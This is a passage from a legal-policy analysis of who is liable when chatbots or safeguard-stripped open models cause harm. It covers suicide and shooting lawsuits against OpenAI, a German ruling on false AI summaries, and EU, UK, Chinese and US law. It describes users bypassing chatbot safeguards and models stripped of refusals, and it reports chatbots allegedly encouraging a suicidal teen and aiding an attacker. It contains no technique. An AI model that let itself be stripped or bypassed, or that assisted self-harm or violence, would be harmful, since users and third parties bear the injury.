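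In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The complaint and the answer are the parties' own accounts, not court findings.

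A user's breach of the terms of service is weak evidence about causation. A company that forbids conversations about self-harm presumably expects some users to attempt them, so the rule helps prove that the misuse was foreseeable. The breach matters more when a jury divides fault, but a jury would normally judge a 16-year-old by what can be expected of someone that age.

The 100 suggestions that he seek help could support either side. They show that OpenAI had taken a precaution that often worked as designed, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger. A jury might accept that a hotline number was a reasonable response to the first message but still think a careful operator would have done something else by the fiftieth.

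How hard the safeguards were to bypass also matters. If only an expert working for seven hours could have done it, OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had no reason to expect a teenager to succeed. If it took him a few minutes, that would support the parents' claim that the design was defective.

### The Florida State University shooting

The people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, now the subject of lawsuits against OpenAI, were not using the chatbot. One victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit and others. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also says that it is not liable for the criminal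 use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

These claimants have one advantage over the Raines, because nobody can say that the victims misused ChatGPT. But they must overcome a mass murderer's decision to kill, which is a very clear example of a later criminal act. Much will depend on what the gunman revealed. Someone who asks when a building is busiest could have an innocent reason, such as planning a catering job. If he has already written about wanting to hurt the people inside, an operator has more reason to recognise the danger, and the attack begins to look like the harm it should have guarded against.

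Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, after expanding an earlier investigation to consider possible criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. In late September, he asked the judge to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures, as Kveglis (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

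The requested halt to new models fits the shooting poorly, because the gunman can only have used a model that existed by April 2025, and the halt would leave current models running. An order to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of violence would address the alleged fault more directly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more state attorneys general filed separate, wider complaints against OpenAI on 14 October, using the same outside lawyers and large identical passages.

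### Views from Munich and London

Unlike the American judges, a Munich court decided the question of liability, ruling against Google in June 2026. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's defence that readers could check the claims themselves. The publishers, like the plumber wrongly called a thief, had no way to make readers check.

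The decision may not last, because Google said within days that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, thinks that if the ruling holds, it could apply to every company whose AI answers questions. Even so, it would not defeat OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, because the people who read Google's summaries were using them as Google intended, and nobody had to bypass a safeguard to produce the false claim.

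The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology. Its statement on liability for AI harms, which does not bind courts, says that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor deliberately misuses an AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the misuse should have been prevented.

In the case of the man with the fake message, this would usually protect the operator of a mainstream chatbot. It would be less likely to protect the website that sells a stripped model, particularly if the site advertised to fraudsters. But the second exception doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what precautions the operator owed and to whom. A court has to decide that before it can say the operator should have prevented the misuse.

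### Section 230 and the First Amendment

American operators have two defences that could end a case before it reaches a jury. The first is Section 230, part of a 1996 law, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on X, the victim can sue the user but generally not X.

Operators can argue that chatbot output is also other people's information, because the user's request prompts it and the model learned from text that others wrote. Claimants reply that the law treats anyone even partly responsible for creating content as its provider. The claimants' argument seems stronger when a chatbot composes a letter from scratch than when it repeats a sentence from a web page. The Munich court applied German law, but if an American court shared its view that the summaries were Google's own words, the defence would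 fail. Model repositories could have a stronger defence under Section 230 than chatbot operators, because other people modify and upload the stripped models.

Character.AI relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and limits when courts can award damages for speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that this defence is strong and that Conway's answer to it is mistaken. An earlier AEI article quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed similar claims against media and technology companies, even over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's output.

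According to MTSU, a university site on the First Amendment, Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Goldman replies that strings of words are speech by definition. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the case, because fraud and threats also consist of words. In 1997 a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI can say that it had no such intention, but a company that advertised a stripped model to criminals would be closer to the publisher's position.

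The two defences also conflict, because a company that calls the output its own speech weakens its claim under Section 230 that someone else provided the information. Goldman suggests that the defendants in Garcia's case emphasised users' rights partly to avoid taking a position on who the speaker was. The tactic worked well enough, but he thinks it confused the judge and meant the defendants gave up some of their best arguments.

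### Whether the user would have gone elsewhere

Neither Conway's ruling nor the Munich one treated the availability of open models as a defence. OpenAI's argument about factual information comes close, because part of its appeal is that the gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere. An operator may soon argue more directly that its carelessness made no difference, since the user would have got the same answer from an open model stripped of its safeguards.

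The argument is relevant in principle, because a court must consider what the user would have done next to decide whether care would have prevented the harm. But the existence of 6,000 stripped models is very weak evidence of what one person would have done. The operator would need evidence about that user, such as a stripped model already on his laptop or a record of moving from one chatbot to another after each refusal.

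Whether a victim can prove that a precaution would have prevented the harm depends heavily on the user. In the invented figures used earlier for displacement, a blocked teenager had a 5% chance of finding a substitute and succeeding with it, so her family could easily show that a precaution would probably have made a difference. A determined attacker had a 72% chance, so his victim could not show this and would lose. If every attacker were like him, every victim would lose, even though 28 of every 100 attackers blocked by the precaution would have failed. Some American states deal with a similar problem in medical cases by letting patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival. Under that approach, a victim with a $1 million loss would receive $280,000.

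Courts could also shift the burden of proving causation to the operator. In 1970 the California Supreme Court heard a case about a father and son who drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor a sign warning that there was none. Nobody saw them drown, and a lifeguard would have been a witness, so the court required the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. There is a good case for similarly requiring a chatbot operator that kept no records or ignored its own alarms to prove that the user would have gone elsewhere and succeeded.

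If two chatbot companies both knowingly assisted the man with his fraud, the argument should not protect either of them. Otherwise each could point to the other, and the woman would recover nothing. A court also should not count a substitute that would have supplied only part of what caused the harm. An open model might have given the gunman the same facts, but if his victims can prove that ChatGPT also encouraged him, OpenAI would have to show that the open model would have encouraged him too.

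### The ruling that would settle most

The most useful decision would come from an appeals court, after a jury trial in a case like the Raines'. It would involve a user who deliberately bypassed a guardrail and an operator that took ordinary precautions. The jury would have made separate findings on whether the operator should have expected the bypass, whether a reasonable precaution would have stopped the conversation, whether the user would have got the same thing elsewhere, and how much of the fault was the user's.

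If the appeals court then held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claim, and that a foreseeable bypass does not break the chain of causation, operators under its jurisdiction would have to design their chatbots to account for users who break the rules. If it held that a deliberate bypass always breaks the chain, users would bear most of the responsibility unless a legislature intervened. The US Supreme Court would make the final decision on the two federal defences, while state courts would still decide most of the law on causation.

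An appeals court ruling may take years, because both sides have reasons to settle. Settling spares a family a trial about its child's last conversations, and it spares the company the risk of a precedent that later claimants could use. Companies have the most reason to settle the cases with the worst facts for them, so the case that reaches an appeals court may be one of the weaker claims against them.

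## Whom current laws reach, and where a privately run model falls outside them

Several legislatures have already passed laws on chatbots or the models behind them, and nearly all of these laws impose duties on whoever offers a product or service to other people. They therefore reach the company behind ChatGPT, and often a website that sells a model stripped of its safeguards. They rarely reach a person who runs such a model on their own laptop, and the exceptions are mostly criminal offences.

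### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The definition sets no minimum size and applies regardless of who trained the model. A two-person website that offers a companion chatbot built on a model stripped of its safeguards is as much an operator as OpenAI.

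The statute defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The girl's chatbot clearly qualifies. ChatGPT probably does too, since some users treat it as a friend. The statute exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The Palo Alto start-up that sells a stripped model for security work could try to claim this exemption.

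An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring suicidal users to a crisis service. This duty covers users of every age, so the operator of the girl's chatbot could not defend itself by saying it thought she was an adult. The operator must also suggest a break every three hours to users it knows are minors, as Public Knowledge notes. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

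SB 243 contains nothing about fraud, so an operator whose chatbot wrote the man's fake message would not have broken it. The law also does not apply to a model he runs on his laptop, because he is not making a platform available to anyone. If he let strangers use the model as a companion over the internet, he would become an operator.

### The EU's duties on models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for chatbots and for the general-purpose models they run on. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. That ban could protect the girl no matter who ran the chatbot, but a regulator would have to show more than that the chatbot failed to mention a hotline.

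The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to a developer that releases its model under a genuinely open licence and publishes the weights. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if anyone can download the weights.

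These duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that the European Commission could enforce the duties only from 2 August 2026. About three weeks later, the Commission sent its first requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among the recipients.

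A website that sells a model stripped of its safeguards must tell users that they are talking to a machine, but it usually has none of the duties of a model developer, because it did not develop the model. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A professional fraudster may not be exempt, but the Act adds little to the fraud law that already applies.

### Why stripping a model falls below the EU threshold

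Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at a modification that uses one third of the computing used to train the original model. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act.

Meta's Llama 3.3, which a journalist stripped in under ten minutes on a laptop, shows how high this threshold is. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

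6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A very fast laptop, performing 10¹⁴ operations a second, would have performed 6 × 10¹⁶ in the journalist's ten minutes. It would have had to run for more than 660 years to make the journalist a provider, the Act's term for a developer.

Removing the safeguards from a larger model costs more, but the computing required is still far below the Commission's thresholds. The estimated $1,200 for GLM-5.3 would buy 300 processor-hours at $4 each. A data-centre processor performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete about 4.3 × 10²⁰ in that time. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ operations, about 77 times what the $1,200 would buy.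 For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵, or about 7,700 times as much as the $1,200 would buy.

The Commission's measure of computing suits heavy further training, which can give a model new abilities that somebody should document and test. It will almost never detect stripping, because stripping only removes refusals.

Lowering the threshold would not help much either. Even if it were set at a millionth of the computing used to train the original model, the journalist would still have fallen below it, while a clinic that trained the model on its own records might not. It would be better to test whether the modifier deliberately removed safeguards. Even then, the guidelines limit a modifier's duties to the modification itself. The modifier would have to document the change, which would be a small burden for someone who already advertises that the model never refuses.

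### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a company's servers, so European claimants should not have to argue, as American claimants have, about whether a chatbot is a product. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law.

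The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The girl could claim if a defect in her chatbot caused her a diagnosable illness. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the woman who sent money to the man could not claim under it, whichever chatbot he had used.

A business that sells access, under its own name, to a model stripped of its safeguards counts as the model's manufacturer. So does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. For most software, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. OpenAI foresaw that people would strip gpt-oss and tested a dangerous version before release, so a modifier could argue that its change was not substantial. That argument would not help a company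 that markets the result under its own name, since it counts as the manufacturer anyway, but it might help a less visible modifier that supplies stripped models to other businesses.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its supplier is not engaged in a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a stripped model for free would therefore usually owe nothing to a person the model injured. Courts will have to decide whether a company is engaged in a commercial activity when it publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid services. A business that builds a product on a hobbyist's free model can be liable for defects in the model, but the hobbyist cannot.

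The Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm from AI under national laws on fault, some of which cover lost money, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate victims, so it can't fully replace the withdrawn proposal.

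### China's rule for content producers

Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public bears responsibility as the producer of the content. It cannot avoid that responsibility by arguing that the words came from the user or the training data. American courts have not settled whether companies bear this responsibility.

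A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, improve the model and report the matter. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must warn or restrict the user, keep records and report the user. The definition of a provider includes individuals, and companies that offer a model through a programming interface, so it can cover both an inference provider and the website that rents a model from it.

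Such a broad rule has a cost, because the illegal content includes political speech that a democracy would protect.

The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover someone in Shanghai who runs a stripped model for himself. It is unclear whether they cover a Chinese developer that publishes weights for download abroad. Z.ai must control its chatbot's output to users in China, but the measures don't apply to the Palo Alto start-up that stripped GLM-5.3 for American customers.

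### Britain's gap for one-to-one chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act, which predates most public concern about chatbots, mainly covers services where users share content with each other and services that search the internet. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content.

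The Act covers at least part of what ChatGPT does because ChatGPT can search the web. Perversely, it may impose no duties on a website that answers questions from a stripped text model, with no search and no way to share the answers. The same problem arose with Grok in January. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the sexualised images, but according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

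On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation, running until 26 January 2027, on closing this gap. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ministers are asking how to regulate these services, not whether to. They propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom and plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Providers would then have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

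The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers the power to make these regulations. It defines an AI service as an internet service that can generate content with AI. This would cover the website with the stripped model and probably many inference providers, but not a model on a laptop, because that is not an internet service. The power extends to the use of AI services for certain serious crimes, including fraud, so ministers could make an operator take precautions against the man's fake message as well as illegal images.

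Ministers may also exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds, which the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) presents as a way to keep the rules proportionate. But a threshold based on the number of users might exempt the small websites with the fewest safeguards. According to the memorandum, the rules could also apply to foreign services that people in Britain can use and that pose a material risk of significant harm to them. A website abroad could, however, ignore a fine more easily than OpenAI could.

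The new power covers only illegal content and crime. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), warns that dangerous but legal output would remain outside it. It gives the example of encouraging self-harm or suicide, but British law already makes much of that a crime. The girl's conversation is a better example because her chatbot probably produced nothing illegal. A separate power in the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which lets ministers restrict children's access to internet services, may help her more. *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) mentions planned rules that would require breaks for users under 18 and ban sexual conversations with them.

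### Offences for makers, possessors and users

Britain has gone further than most countries in creating offences that apply to individuals as well as companies. Since 6 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* took effect, it has been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This applies whether the user asks Grok or runs a model at home.

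Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, also makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Merely possessing such a tool is not an offence. The offence applies only if a reasonable person would think the accused had made or supplied the tool for that use, so a company that offers a general image editor would probably not be liable. Anyone charged can also defend themselves by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent, which would be hard for someone who had removed a model's safeguards. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) that the offence applies to both companies and individuals. The police have had guidance on it since October, in the Home Office's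 *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply something made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Parliament has passed the section, but the official text still marked it as not in force in late August 2026. Once it takes effect, police who find a model made or adapted for this purpose on a laptop will not need to prove that its owner used it.

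According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the law targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers. Making or possessing abuse images was already illegal, but the specialised models were not. A repository that unknowingly stores one of these models is not liable if it removes the model promptly after finding out. The factsheet also describes a separate power to let approved organisations possess such models for testing.

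Parliament could write this possession offence because the models it covers have a single purpose and no legitimate private use. A ban on possessing any stripped model would also catch security testers, novelists and people who dislike needless refusals. Most of the thousands of stripped text models online could help with fraud, but hardly any are useful only for fraud.

Whether British fraud law covers a privately run model depends on what its owner intends. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to possess any article for use in fraud, including a program or electronic data. A man who keeps an ordinary model on his laptop to write messages that pretend to come from the recipient's son therefore commits a crime before he sends any. Supplying a model with the intention that others use it for fraud is also an offence. The prosecution has to prove the intention, which is hard if the police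 find only the model and easy if they also find a list of targets.

### Proposals in the United States

The American proposals would mostly extend the law's reach over companies. The AI LEAD Act, still a bill, would make the developer primarily responsible when an AI system causes harm. As Public Knowledge describes it, a developer would have to prove it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. A deployer, roughly an operator in this debate, would be liable only if it intentionally misused the system or substantially modified it in a way the developer had neither authorised nor anticipated.

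This raises the same difficulty as the European directive. Every developer of an open-weight model now expects somebody to remove its safeguards. On a literal reading, someone who sells a model after removing them could argue that the developer expected the change and should be liable for it. The sponsors could prevent this by making anyone who deliberately removes safeguards liable, whether or not the developer expected it.

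New Jersey legislators are considering strict liability for chatbot providers. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, which quotes the National Law Review, reports that Assembly Bill A5607 was introduced on 5 October 2026. A committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. The bill follows the People-First model bill and would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots. A website that sold a stripped model would presumably count as a provider, but someone who ran one only for his own use would not.

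The Senate negotiators' September plan addresses catastrophic risks. Stan reports that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent such risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. For open-weight models, this power would matter most before the weights are published, as with the SAFE AI Act draft. The plan would also override state AI laws. No text had appeared by mid-September, but depending on its wording, those laws could include SB 243. The girl would then lose a duty that protects her now, and the plan's new duties would not cover her.

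Of these proposals, only the bipartisan call by senators targets users as well as makers, by making both liable. Even so, Law360 describes its purpose as giving companies more incentive to prevent harm.

### The three settings compared

The table shows who owes a duty, or can face liability or punishment, under the main laws and under Britain's planned regulations.

| Law and its state | Large hosted chatbot | Stripped model sold as a service | Stripped model on a laptop |
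|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force | The operator, if the chatbot can act as a companion | The operator, on the same condition | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, duties on models, enforceable since August 2026 | The developer | The original developer, but not the modifier | The original developer, but not the modifier or user |
| EU Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer, for injury but not lost money | The seller, for injury but not lost money | Usually nobody, if a hobbyist gave the model away |
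| China's interim measures, in force | The provider, as content producer | The provider, if it serves the public in China | Nobody |
| UK Online Safety Act, in force | The provider, if the chatbot searches the web or lets users share content | Often nobody | Nobody |
| UK regulations, at consultation | The provider | The provider, unless exempt | Nobody |
| UK offence of supplying tools for fake intimate images, in force | The operator, only if it supplies the chatbot for that use | The maker and seller, if the tool is for that use | Whoever made or supplied such a tool, but not its possessor |
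| UK offence concerning generators of child abuse images, not in force in late August 2026 | The operator, only if the system was made or adapted for that use | The maker and seller, on the same condition | The maker, supplier and possessor, on the same condition |
| UK Fraud Act, in force | The user | The user, and a seller who intends the fraud | The user, even for keeping a model for fraud |

### Which gaps a wider definition could close

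Legislators could close most of the gaps in the middle column by changing definitions. Britain needs only to extend its definition of a regulated service to one-to-one chatbots, and to avoid exempting small services that have removed their safeguards. California could add fraud duties that apply whether or not a chatbot is a companion. If someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards and supplies it commercially, the Commission could treat them as responsible for the resulting model, however little computing the removal took. All these changes would reach businesses that have customers, and usually a payment account that investigators can trace.

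A definition could also include companies further from the user. China's definition already covers companies that provide a programming interface. Other legislatures could extend theirs to inference providers and repositories, though this would not affect copies of a model already downloaded.

A legislature could declare that everyone who runs a model at home is an operator with a duty to install filters. A man who used his model to defraud a woman would ignore that duty, and no regulator could check for filters without searching his computer, so the duty would burden only the people who obeyed it. The law can reach him only as a suspect, and if he lives in a country that will not investigate him, redefining an operator will not help the woman.
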